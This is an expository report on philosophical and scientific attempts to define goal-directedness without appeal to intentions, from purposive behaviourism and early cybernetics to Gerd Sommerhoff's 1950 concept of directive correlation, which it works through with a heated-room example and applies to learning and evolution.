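# Defining purposiveness without intentions: Sommerhoff's capacity criterion and its critics

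## The question and the first answers: signs of purpose and feedback, to 1950

Purposiveness, or goal-directedness, is the property of being directed at an outcome. People show it when they walk to a shop to buy bread, but biologists and engineers also attribute it to embryos, bacteria, kidneys, thermostats and guided weapons. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a test for purposiveness that makes no reference to minds. A system passes if its make-up is such that, across a range of circumstances, it would respond to each in the way needed to reach the same outcome. This report calls the test the capacity criterion; Sommerhoff called the relation behind it "directive correlation". By then, students of animal behaviour had been arguing for about thirty years over whether science could keep the idea of purpose, and engineers and mathematicians had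 joined them in the 1940s.

The difficulty arises in ordinary cases. A tadpole turns into a frog, and if it loses the tip of its tail on the way, it will usually grow a new one. A falcon follows a pigeon through every turn, and a heat-seeking missile does much the same with an aircraft. The natural explanation of what each is doing now mentions something that has not happened yet: the frog, the kill or the hit. But a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and the later event may never happen, because a heron may eat the tadpole. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes the passage as typical of scientists' distaste for the whole subject.

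Intentions easily explain how people can act for the sake of a future outcome. Von Glasersfeld gives the example of someone who jogs for the sake of health. Future health does not move the jogger's legs, but the jogger already believes from past experience that jogging improves health, and this belief can help cause the jogging. An intention is a mental state of this sort, an aim at an outcome that the agent has in mind. A falcon may have something like an intention too, but few people would credit one to a growing tail, and nobody needs to credit one to a missile. Either the tail and the missile are not really directed at anything, or something can be directed at an outcome without having it in mind. Sommerhoff took the second view, as did most of the people in this section.

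### What the definition may not use

A goal is the outcome at which a behaviour or process is directed, whereas a function is what a part or trait is for. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) gives the example of shivering, whose function is to help keep the body at 37°C. Maintaining that temperature is the goal of the heat-regulating system as a whole. Some philosophers, including Nagel, hold that functions depend on goals in this way. But a thing can have a function without having a goal. A clock is for telling the time, but its hands are not directed at any particular position, and if someone pushes them back an hour, the clock does not make up the lost time.

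A definition of purpose without intentions cannot equate the missile's goal with whatever its designers intended. Tugby points out that this would explain one purposive notion by another, leaving the original question unanswered. It would also give wrong answers. A device that came together by accident could pursue a target as well as one that an engineer designed. A weapon could also home on innocent people, and so be directed at them, contrary to all its designer's intentions.

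The definition also cannot use "trying", "seeking" or "in order to", which already contain the idea of purpose, or "goal", unless that word can be replaced with a neutral description of some outcome. Nagel calls theories that accept these restrictions "system-property" accounts. On these accounts, being goal-directed consists in how a system is organised and how it behaves here and now. Natural selection may explain how falcons came to be organised as they are, and the work of engineers may explain the same about the missile, but on a system-property account neither history is part of what it is to be goal-directed.

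### Signs of purpose in behaviour

In the early twentieth century, such an account was most needed by American psychologists who wanted to study behaviour without reports of inner experience but thought that animals plainly pursue things. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls them purposive behaviourists. Their opponent, John B. Watson, explained behaviour in terms of stimuli and muscular reactions. Edward Tolman, the best known of the purposive behaviourists, dismissed this as "muscle twitchism" and held that the behaviour of a whole animal has properties that its twitches lack. He looked for two signs of purpose. The first was persistence, meaning that the animal keeps going until it reaches or escapes a particular thing. The second was teachability, which he called docility. An animal that fails turns to trial and error, and over time it settles on the trials that succeed more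 efficiently.

In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane published a rat experiment that counts against describing behaviour as a series of muscle twitches. He was studying the part that kinaesthesis (an animal's sense of its own movements) plays in learning a maze. If a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, each set off by the feel of the one before, then changing the movements should wreck its performance. Sommerhoff, who took up the case in 1974, reported that when the maze is flooded and the rat is dropped in at the entrance, it swims to the food box. Paddling uses different muscular contractions from running and feels different, but the rat still ends up in the same place. Sommerhoff concluded, in words that von Glasersfeld quotes, that to list an animal's responses in experiments of this kind is "to list the goals rather than the movements". That seems right, but although the experiment rules out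 a fixed chain of movements, it doesn't show what the rat has in its place, which might well be some inner map of the maze.

Tolman found it hard to say what the signs were signs of. At first he held that purpose is itself a feature of behaviour that anyone can observe. His student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was inferring purpose from the behaviour. By 1928, as Nahas recounts, Tolman had conceded this, but he insisted that the inferred purpose was still objective and did not depend on how the animal feels. The concession is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define purpose, because the behaviour from which we infer a purpose may be evidence of it without defining it.

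Others in the group came closer to a definition. Edwin Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other, wired so that light on the spot makes the fin beat. With one spot and one fin, it can only turn in circles. With a second, mirror-image pair, each turn that goes too far exposes the other spot, which corrects the turn, so the creature swims towards the light. The direction comes from how the two reflexes are combined, since each works as before and neither alone is directed at the light. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, a 1917 paper, the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave a general formula for cases like this one and the thermostat. The environment's action is the independent variable, the organism's response is the dependent variable, and the outcome is constant.

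That is very close to what Sommerhoff would write thirty-three years later. Yet Perry doubted that it described purpose. A thermostat responds to a change in its environment with a complementary change, but Perry saw no reason to add that it does so *for the sake of* the constant result. He thought only an animal that had learned could act for the sake of a result. Such an animal has kept up its efforts under some lasting drive, tried several actions, and retained the one that satisfied the drive. Only then has anything selected the action as a means to an end. On this view, the thermostat's kind of adjustment is real and deserves its own name, but it falls short of purpose.

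The fullest list of signs from the period is the work of E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, in a chapter of 1945 that has since reappeared in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). He gave five, and said that they hold normally, though not invariably:

1. Action stops when the goal is reached.
2. If the goal is not reached, action usually continues.
3. The action may vary. Other methods take over from one that fails, or make up for one that has become weak.
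4. The same goal may come about in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end-state is more constant than the route to it.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

Russell meant the list to cover growth and physiology as well as behaviour, and his best examples are of things no one would call deliberate. A beetle on its back struggles until it is upright. If it is given something to cling to, it stops struggling, although it has not turned over by its own efforts. Experiments on the red cells in rabbits' blood show the same thing with better controls. When a rabbit is bled, its bone marrow makes new cells until the count is back to normal. When an unbled rabbit is given extra blood, its body destroys the surplus. But when a rabbit is bled and the lost blood is promptly replaced by transfusion, the marrow makes no new cells and the body destroys none of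 the introduced ones. The trigger is therefore the gap between the present count and the normal one, not the wound or the foreign blood.

For the third sign he used *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives anchored in a tube. The zoologist H. S. Jennings had exposed it to a stream of carmine particles. At first the *Stentor* takes some of them in, then it bends to one side. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia two or three times, which drives the water away. If that fails, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. When it comes out and meets the particles again, it contracts at once instead of bending or reversing. It repeats this for ten or fifteen minutes, then tears loose and swims off to make a tube elsewhere. Sometimes the reversal comes before the bending. Compensation has limits. A dung beetle without its hind legs will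 roll its ball with the middle pair and the stumps, and if it has lost the middle pair too, it will push with the end of its abdomen, but a beetle without its forelegs is helpless.

The list is a very good field guide, but as a definition it breaks the restriction set out above, because nearly every item uses the word "goal" or an equivalent, and one must already know the goal to apply them. The fifth sign differs in kind from the others and is harder to observe. It reflects Russell's conviction that only living things are directive and that mechanism cannot explain their directiveness. He was equally firm that directiveness is not conscious purpose, since he thought organisms strive mostly without foresight of the end. But the first four signs are not restricted to organisms, and two years before his book came out, three other authors had put a torpedo in the same class as a cat.

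### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) is a seven-page essay by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this device would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

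They looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out of it, and left its internal structure aside. They defined "behaviour" as any change in an entity with respect to its surroundings. This is too broad to be useful, so they narrowed it in stages. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for it, and passive when it does not, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and otherwise purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

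Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow denied that every machine is purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel so that it will not favour any result. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but one can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun works. They did call some machines intrinsically purposeful, such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

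The paper became famous for its next division, which separates purposeful behaviour guided by feedback from purposeful behaviour that is not. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees to alter the strike once it has begun. A machine that steers towards a moving lamp, by contrast, uses feedback throughout. A light-sensitive cell registers the direction of the light, and the difference between that direction and the machine's heading is the error. The machine turns to reduce the error, which changes what the cell registers, and the new error drives the next correction. If the lamp moves, the error grows and the correction grows with it. Engineers call such feedback negative because the returning signal opposes the deviation; in positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, it adds to the original signal. The word "teleological" traditionally describes whatever happens for the sake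 of an end, but Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved it for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback.

This largely removes the puzzle about future causes, because every step in the loop is an ordinary cause that comes before its effect. The three authors freely use the phrase "signals from the goal", which can mislead because "goal" may mean either the lamp or the collision with the lamp. Signals arrive from the lamp, which exists now, but not from the collision, which has not happened. A present error steers the machine, and the collision enters the explanation only as the state in which that error would be zero.

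Feedback can also go wrong, and the way it does so was the authors' best evidence that they had found something real. Some arithmetic, which is not theirs, shows the pattern. Suppose the machine is 10 degrees off course and each correction turns it back by a fixed multiple *k* of the error just measured. The error after each step is then (1 − *k*) times the error before. With *k* = 0.5, the error runs 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and shrinks towards zero. With *k* = 2.5, it runs 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, because each correction overshoots the mark by more than the previous error. In real machines, sluggishness and delay can cause this as well as excessive correction, with a similar result. The machine swings from side to side in widening arcs and misses its target.

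Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this, and Rosenblueth knew of some at once. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may show nothing wrong at rest. But when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The paper proposes that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Unlike most earlier theories of purpose, the analogy with a badly adjusted machine had produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

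Feedback behaviour divides again according to whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and nothing suggests that it anticipates where a moving source will be. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach. On this scheme, the difference between an amoeba and a person is one of degree, and machines fall at various points on the same scale.

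The scheme has two weaknesses. The first is that the definition of purposeful behaviour uses the phrase "may be interpreted" without specifying who does the interpreting or on what grounds. The authors admitted that the definition was vague and defended it by appeal to voluntary action. They said that when we decide to drink, we select a purpose rather than a set of muscular contractions, and the rest follows automatically. They called this a physiological fact. It may be one, but it is not obvious that an account limited to inputs and outputs can rely on it, and choosing a purpose looks much like having an intention. The second weakness is an inconsistency. They classed the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that they were using "feedback" in two senses, one for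 a signal that merely starts the movement and one for signals that continue to guide it. This charitable reading is probably correct, but it means that negative feedback, in the guiding sense, defines only what they called teleological behaviour and leaves purpose in general undefined.

They thought teleology had been discredited because people took it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that scientists had thrown out purpose along with the later cause. This is persuasive, but they also made the odd claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", although their own account of the torpedo is causal throughout. Nahas considers several readings and prefers one on which causes belong to the study of an object's insides and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour, so that asking about a backward cause mixes two points of view. That may be right,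 but the feedback loop answers the worry about backward causes better than the claim that purpose is independent of causality does.

### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, rejected almost all of this. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

Some of his points were about wording, and they were damaging. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that if behaviour is any change in an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object "behaves" whenever things around it move. He also noted that the definition of a goal rests on the word "correlation", which appears once and is never explained. In the ordinary loose sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading the definition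 excludes almost nothing, since a stone that comes to rest in a ditch has reached a definite spatial relation to the ditch.

He also raised deeper objections. One was that if mechanical causes explain everything the torpedo does, talk of purpose adds nothing. Another was that nobody can pick out *the* goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on some human purpose. For example, we say that the torpedo's goal is the ship because we know what navies want.

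In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their best reply is an example in which a car follows a man along a road, plainly to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver was a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. The man can tell what the car is directed at without knowing who or what is driving it. They held that purpose must be recognisable from the nature of the act, not from speculation about the structure of whatever performs it. Cziko uses the passage as an epigraph in *The Engineering of Purpose*.

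The example answers fairly well the charge that human purposes have been smuggled in. It also suggests an answer to the charge that talk of purpose is superfluous, though the two authors may not have put it this way. A full account of the car's circuits explains each turn of the wheel, but saying that the car is after the man adds a further truth about the car, that it would have turned left if he had. The example does not establish that purpose *consists* in such behaviour, which was also Tolman's difficulty with signs. Someone who believes that real purpose needs a mind can agree that the two cars are indistinguishable from the roadside and still say that only one of them contains a purpose.

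The reply also had a drawback. Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, in which the object does not supply its own energy. Nahas reports that their examples include a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. The needle does come to point north from any starting position, but if that makes its behaviour purposeful, the classification no longer seems to separate falcons from mere physical objects.

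In the rejoinder Taylor accepted one criticism, that he had attacked other people's idea of purpose without offering his own. He then defined behaviour as purposive when the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit, as when someone whose chair collapses can be said to have believed it would hold without having thought about it. On that definition neither the torpedo nor the growing tadpole has a purpose. He also remarked that Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. The two sides disagreed less about the facts of torpedoes than about whether a theory of purpose may start from the human case and cover only agents with desires and beliefs, or must cover everything that behaves in the same adaptable way. If it must cover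 everything, feedback is a poor place to begin the definition, because it is one mechanism among others and the snake's strike works without it.

### Plasticity and persistence

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite began at the other end, with the outcome. He presented his account to the Aristotelian Society in a paper of 1946–47 and gave it in full in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). It requires no particular mechanism. Take a system in some initial state, and call the state *e*. Around it there is a set of conditions that bear on what will happen, *f*. For a falcon on a perch, *f* would include where the pigeon is, which way it breaks, and the wind. Together *e* and *f* determine a chain of causes and effects, and the chain either ends in an outcome of a given type, *G*, or does not. Now collect every *f* for which it does:

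*V* = { *f* : the chain that starts from *e* under conditions *f* ends in *G* }

Braithwaite called this set the variancy. The behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* when the set has more than one member, that is, when the system reaches the same end under more than one set of conditions. Systems can also be compared by their plasticity. If one falcon catches pigeons in every wind in which another does, and in some stronger winds too, its variancy contains the other's and its behaviour is more plastic. Every chain runs forward in time, and the end appears only as the last link that the different chains share, so the definition needs neither a future cause nor an intention. It replaces "goal" with "an outcome of type *G*", the replacement that Russell's list lacked.

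Tugby defines plasticity in words, as reaching an outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths, and pairs it with persistence. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range, whether they arise inside or outside it, and so stays on course for that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A gust counts as a disturbance only if it would have carried the falcon wide of the pigeon, and the falcon shows persistence when it banks and closes the distance again. Both terms also apply to systems that hold a state steady rather than chase a target. The body shows plasticity by keeping its temperature at 37°C in a wide range of surroundings, and persistence by making up for a sudden chill.

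A system can have plasticity without persistence, though the two are easily confused. A snake can hit frogs in many different positions, so its behaviour is plastic. But it cannot correct a strike once it has begun, so it has no persistence during the strike, and a frog that jumps in time is safe. Persistence always brings plasticity with it, because a system that successfully compensates for a disturbance reaches its outcome both with and without the disturbance, and its variancy therefore has at least two members.

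Most of the older signs of purpose fit under plasticity or persistence. Russell's constant end-state with varying routes is plasticity. The renewed and altered efforts of *Stentor* and the beetle's use of its middle legs are persistence, and negative feedback is a common way of achieving it. Russell's first sign, that action stops at the goal, has no counterpart. This may be an advantage, because a warm-blooded animal has to keep itself warm continuously. Braithwaite's set of conditions does not explain why the outcome follows under each of them. The system might respond differently to each condition, as the falcon does, or some other feature of the situation might produce the same outcome whatever the system does. Sommerhoff's directive correlation made the match between response and circumstance the centre of the definition.

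## Sommerhoff's definition of 1950

Gerd Sommerhoff (1915–2002) came to biology from other fields. He grew up in Germany and the Netherlands, then studied engineering in Zurich and philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. During the Second World War the British authorities interned him in Canada as an enemy alien. After his release in 1942 he taught science at the Dragon School, a preparatory school in Oxford, and remained a schoolteacher for decades.

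According to Sommerhoff, theoretical biology has to discover how "myriads of blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic, atoms" can obey physics and chemistry and yet join in organic wholes whose activities look purposeful. *Analytical Biology*, a book of some two hundred pages, addresses this problem. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and leading cybernetician, copied out Sommerhoff's sentence about it in January 1952, in a notebook now online at ashby.info. Sommerhoff thought this appearance of purpose sets living things apart. Ramellini (2015), in *Biological Finality in the Philosophy of Life and Organisms*, quotes him as writing that life, as we observe it, is "nothing if not just this manifestation of apparent purposiveness" and of organic order. The word "apparent" leaves open what lies behind the appearance and need not mean that the appearance is deceptive.

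Sommerhoff believed that biology had no exact concept of purposiveness, the feature that distinguishes its subject. Descriptions of purposive activity usually refer to a future goal. He thought this reference was essential to their meaning, but it makes the future seem to act on the present. Vitalists had tried to explain purposiveness by positing a special agent in living matter, such as a vital force or an "entelechy", an approach Sommerhoff thought biologists had largely abandoned. He wanted to keep the reference to a future event and state its meaning in physical terms.

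Sommerhoff hoped his result would matter well beyond biology. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Ramellini also quotes, he argued that anyone who says that God exists implies that some events in nature are purposive, and that the claim therefore has factual content, which positivists denied. His definition does not depend on this argument.

### From appropriate response to directive correlation

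Sommerhoff began by defining what makes a response appropriate. If a frog sits 20 degrees to the left of the snake whose strike is too fast to correct, a strike 20 degrees to the left is appropriate, because that strike and the frog's position together lead to a catch, and a strike in a clearly different direction would not. A response is appropriate only in relation to a circumstance and an outcome. The same strike would be useless against a frog on the right.

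This is a low standard, since a snake that struck in random directions would sometimes succeed. Calling the strike an adaptation to the frog's position also implies that if the frog had been 20 degrees to the right, the snake would have struck to the right. Adaptation concerns a set of circumstances, only one of which is actual, and a suitable response to each.

Light and nerve impulses take time to travel, so the snake responds to where the frog was a fraction of a second earlier, not to where it is at the moment of the strike. As long as the frog sits still, that earlier position also determines where the frog is now, so a single prior condition fixes both the circumstance and the response. Sommerhoff named this condition the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". Perry's formula of 1917 had no such variable and made the organism's response depend directly on the environment's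 action, which leaves out the delay between them.

The coenetic variable belongs to a time *t*₀, the circumstance *E* and the response *R* to a later time *t*₁, and the outcome *G*, which Sommerhoff called the focal condition, to a time *t*₂ later still. Slightly reworded, the definition runs as follows. *R* is directively correlated to *E* in respect of *G* if the physical system that contains them has such a make-up that some condition at *t*₀, with a set of possible alternative values, meets two requirements:

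1. In the given circumstances, any variation of the coenetic variable within that set brings with it a variation of both *E* and *R*.
2. Every pair of *E* and *R* that results, including the actual pair, is a matched pair from two corresponding lists of possible values. In the given circumstances all the matched pairs, but no other pairs from the lists, bring about *G*.

A simpler notation than Sommerhoff's makes the structure easier to see. Let *c* be a value of the coenetic variable, and let *E*(*c*) and *R*(*c*) be the circumstance and the response that follow from it. For any two different values *c* and *c*′ in the set:

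*E*(*c*) ≠ *E*(*c*′) and *R*(*c*) ≠ *R*(*c*′)

*E*(*c*) together with *R*(*c*) brings about *G*

*E*(*c*) together with *R*(*c*′) does not bring about *G*

With *n* values in the set, there are *n*² ways to combine a circumstance with a response. Only *n* of them lead to the outcome, and the system produces exactly those *n*. Directive correlation is this relation between a response and a circumstance. A system meets the capacity criterion when its make-up ensures that its responses stand in this relation to its circumstances.

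### The heated room

Suppose a room must stay within two degrees of 20 °C and loses 0.1 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. When it is −10 °C outside, the room must be 30 degrees warmer than the air to stay at 20 °C, so a heater must supply 3 kW. At 0 °C the heater must supply 2 kW, and at 10 °C, 1 kW. With any other output, the room warms or cools until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. The table gives the temperature the room settles at for each of the nine combinations of outdoor temperature and heater output.

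| Outdoor temperature | Heat loss at 20 °C | Heater at 1 kW | Heater at 2 kW | Heater at 3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 3 kW | 0 °C | 10 °C | **20 °C** |
| 0 °C | 2 kW | 10 °C | **20 °C** | 30 °C |
| 10 °C | 1 kW | **20 °C** | 30 °C | 40 °C |

The heater now has a sensor on the outside wall and a circuit that sets its output to 0.1 kW for every degree the outdoor air is below 20 °C. The outdoor temperature at *t*₀ is the coenetic variable. It changes both the rate at which the room loses heat through the walls at *t*₁ (the circumstance) and, through the sensor, the heater's output at *t*₁ (the response). The focal condition is that the room is near 20 °C at *t*₂. Only the three pairs on the diagonal, out of nine, meet this condition, and the heater produces exactly those three. Of the 27 ways to assign one of the three outputs to each of the three outdoor temperatures, only one meets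 it at all three temperatures.

A heater fixed at 2 kW succeeds in one of the three cases. It fails the first requirement because its output does not vary. A heater wired backwards, so that it gives 1 kW at −10 °C and 3 kW at 10 °C, meets the first requirement but fails the second. It also succeeds only at 0 °C, leaving the room too cold at −10 °C and too hot at 10 °C.

The words "but no other pairs" exclude a different sort of case. Imagine that the householder sings one song on cold mornings, another on cool ones and a third on mild ones, while the heater with the sensor warms the room. The song and the heat loss both vary with the outdoor temperature, and the room is always warm afterwards. But the room would be just as warm if the householder swapped the songs, so the singing is not directively correlated to anything in respect of the warmth.

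A perfect record of success is not enough for directive correlation, because the requirement of a coenetic variable excludes luck. A visitor who turns the dial on an ordinary heater without thinking might happen to choose 3 kW, 2 kW and 1 kW on the three days that need them. Every matched pair of weather and setting has then occurred, and no mismatched pair has. But no earlier variable influenced both the weather and the visitor's choice, and the setting would probably be wrong on a fourth day.

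The room also shows how Sommerhoff's relation differs from plasticity, which Braithwaite defined by counting the conditions under which a system reaches the same end. With the heater fixed at 2 kW, the room settles 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If it is between −2 °C and 2 °C outdoors, the room settles within two degrees of 20 °C, so the variancy has many members and the heater counts as plastic. But the heater's output doesn't change with the weather, and the room stays in range only because the two-degree tolerance absorbs the changes. Under Sommerhoff's definition, the fixed heater is not directed at keeping the room warm, which seems the better verdict.

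The same tolerance causes a problem for the second requirement if one reads it strictly. The right output is 2 kW when it is 0 °C outdoors and 1.9 kW when it is 1 °C, but 1.9 kW at 0 °C would leave the room at 19 °C, which is within the tolerance. A mismatched pair therefore brings about the focal condition. The definition still holds because it requires only *some* set of values for which the match is exact, and −10, 0 and 10 °C are far enough apart to form one. This solution is sensible, but it makes the relation easy to satisfy, since two suitable values would be enough.

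### What would happen in other weather

On a day when it is 0 °C outside, the heater with the sensor and the fixed heater each give 2 kW, and the room stays at 20 °C. Only the heater with the sensor is directively correlated to the heat loss, but no measurement of that day's temperatures and outputs could show this. If it had been −10 °C, the heater with the sensor would have given more heat, while the fixed heater would still have given 2 kW.

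In this sense, the definition concerns a capacity. If it stayed 0 °C outside the house until both heaters wore out, it would still be true that the first would have given 3 kW in a frost, for the same kind of reason that a sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble. The sensor and the circuit, which are there the whole time, make it true. Tugby accordingly puts Sommerhoff with Nagel among the theorists who added mechanistic or modal conditions (modal conditions are about what could or would happen) to an account based on patterns of behaviour. Sommerhoff's condition entered the later literature in this form. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, in a 2002 summary that Ramellini quotes, describes a goal-directed system as one "disposed to vary its behavior in whatever way is required" to maintain a result.

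One can investigate a capacity before it has been exercised, by waiting for the weather to change, reading the circuit diagram or interfering with the sensor. If someone holds an ice pack at −10 °C against the sensor when the outdoor air is at 0 °C, the heater will go up to 3 kW and the room will warm to 30 °C. This shows that the heater does not detect the room's heat loss. Its output normally matches that loss only because the outdoor air governs both, and the ice pack cools the sensor without cooling the walls.

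Sommerhoff's definition removes the vagueness of "may be interpreted" in the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave. An observer may propose any *G* for the heated room, depending on their interests. Whether the heater's output is directively correlated to the heat loss in respect of that *G* can then be calculated from the physical properties of the room and the heating system.

The phrase "in the given circumstances" means that everything the coenetic variable does not affect stays fixed, here the mains supply, the closed window and the empty room. If the supply counts as background, the heater meets the definition. If the supply is part of the coenetic variable, a power cut is one of its possible values, and the heater fails for that value because it gives no heat. Neither choice is wrong, but a statement of directive correlation is incomplete until it specifies which conditions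 vary and which stay fixed. Loose claims about what a system "would do" often leave this out.

### Degrees

Sommerhoff allowed for degrees of directive correlation. The degree is higher when response and circumstance stay matched over a wider range of the coenetic variable. A heater with a maximum output of 3 kW can hold a room at 20 °C down to −10 °C outdoors. At −15 °C, holding that temperature would take 3.5 kW, more than the heater can supply, so the room sinks to 15 °C. A 4 kW heater with the same kind of sensor can hold the room at 20 °C down to −20 °C. Its range includes all of the smaller heater's range and extends further, so its degree of directive correlation is higher.

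Other comparisons are less clear. A 4 kW heater that cannot cool the room works from −20 °C to 20 °C. A 2 kW heater combined with an equally strong cooler works from 0 °C to 40 °C. Each range spans 40 degrees and neither contains the other. One might call the two systems equal, or weight each temperature by how often it occurs, in which case the first would rank higher in Oslo and the second in Cairo. The definition alone does not supply a scale, so it ranks two systems securely only when one range includes the other. The same is true of Braithwaite's comparison of variancies.

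The number of variables matters as well as the range of each. A room's temperature depends on the people in it as well as the weather, since each person gives off roughly 0.1 kW of heat. A system that adjusts to three outdoor temperatures and three sizes of gathering has to match nine situations instead of three. Organisms adjust to far more combinations. A falcon chasing a pigeon must adjust its flight to the pigeon's speed and direction, the wind and its own fatigue, all at once.

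Treating directive correlation as a matter of degree also makes it somewhat less important whether a thing has any at all. If two alternative values are enough for directive correlation, a great many things will have a little of it, and it matters more that a falcon has so much. A scale of degrees cannot settle whether some of the things with a little should count as having none.

### From behaviour to evolution

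The definition fixes the order of its three times but does not limit the intervals between them. Sommerhoff used this to apply the same relation to behaviour, learning and evolution, distinguished by the length of time involved. The snake's strike is at the short end, where the coenetic variable precedes the response by a fraction of a second. Physiological regulation is also at the short end, although shivering or sweating may take minutes.

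In learning, the coenetic variable precedes the behaviour by hours, days or years. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat in a maze with the food always in the left-hand arm, and tests it a week later. The coenetic variable is the experimenter's choice of where to put the food during training. It determines where the food is on the day of the test and, through the rat's experience, which way the rat turns. If the food had always been on the right, it would be there on the day of the test and the rat would turn right. Of the four combinations of food location and turn, only the two that match lead to food.

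This works only if the food stays where it was. If someone moves it the night before the test, the rat's turn no longer suits the circumstances. The short-term case has the same weakness, since a frog that jumps during the strike escapes. A response based on an earlier condition is reliable only to the extent that the condition still determines present circumstances, and longer intervals require a more stable environment.

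In evolution the interval spans many generations, and the response may be a lasting trait instead of an act. Hares that live where snow lies all winter are an example. The climate of past centuries explains why the ground is white this January. It also explains why the hares are white, since predators caught the darker ones. Had the climate been milder, the ground would have been brown, and the surviving hares probably would have been too. White hares on snow and brown hares on earth tend to escape notice, while the other two combinations do not. Variation in coats and the deaths of conspicuous hares play the role here that the sensor plays for the heater, without any individual hare responding to anything.

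An animal can depend on correlations at several time scales at once. A hare crouches when a hawk passes over, runs for cover whose position it has learned, and has a coat shaped by its ancestors' predators. A correlation can also hold at one time scale and fail at another. Some hares change colour with the season, in a moult triggered by day length. Over evolutionary time the moult has come to match the usual dates of the snow, but in a year when the snow melts early, a white hare sits on brown ground and its coat does not adjust. The hare's colour is adapted to the climate of the past and only loosely to this year's weather, so it would be misleading to say simply that it is, or is not, adapted to the snow.

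Sommerhoff applies one relation on every time scale, so he can say what reflexes, habits and inherited traits have in common when biologists call them adaptations. The evolutionary case is by far the weakest of the three. We can say with confidence what the heater would have done at −10 °C, but what a lineage would have done under another climate depends on which mutations happened to arise, and the lineage might have died out. The claim that the hares would have matched the ground whatever its colour may well be false. If so, the match holds over a narrower range than the hares' close fit to the actual ground suggests.

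### Where intentions drop out

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restated Sommerhoff's scheme in their own notation and illustrated it with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The coenetic variable combines the angle at which the bird comes over, the hunter's posture, and the direction of the wind and the light, all of which differ from shot to shot. These affect the flight of the bird and the handling of the gun, which make up the circumstance, and also what goes on in the hunter's brain, which is the response. The focal condition is that the shot hits the bird.

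The hunter presumably wants to hit the pheasant and knows that he does, and the description is compatible with this. If the intention is a state of the brain, it is one of the many things through which the sight of the bird affects the aim of the gun. In an automatic gun, some circuit has the same role. The definition requires the coenetic variable to make a suitable difference to the response but does not specify how. Intentions, like sensors, can therefore be part of the connection, although the definition mentions neither.

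This puts Sommerhoff at odds with Taylor, who in the same year made purpose depend on desire and belief. The heater with the sensor passes Sommerhoff's test but fails Taylor's. A farmer who dances for rain, wanting it and believing that the dance will bring it, passes Taylor's test but fails Sommerhoff's. The dance has no effect on whether it rains, so it is not directively correlated to the state of the sky in respect of rain. Most people would rightly say that the farmer is dancing for a purpose, so Sommerhoff's definition does not cover everything we ordinarily call purpose. It picks out the property of being suited to an outcome across varying circumstances, which effective human action shares with strikes and heaters, and it excludes ineffective action even when it is sincere.

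A test of purposiveness for systems also has to identify whose purpose it is. The hunter's intention would settle this, but the definition does not, because its two requirements treat *E* and *R* exactly alike. If the aim of the gun is directively correlated to the flight of the pheasant in respect of a hit, then the flight of the pheasant is directively correlated to the aim of the gun in respect of a hit, yet the pheasant is not trying to be shot. In other cases the symmetry does no harm. When someone walks, the movements of the two legs and the trunk suit one another, and it would be artificial to call one of them the response and the others the circumstance.

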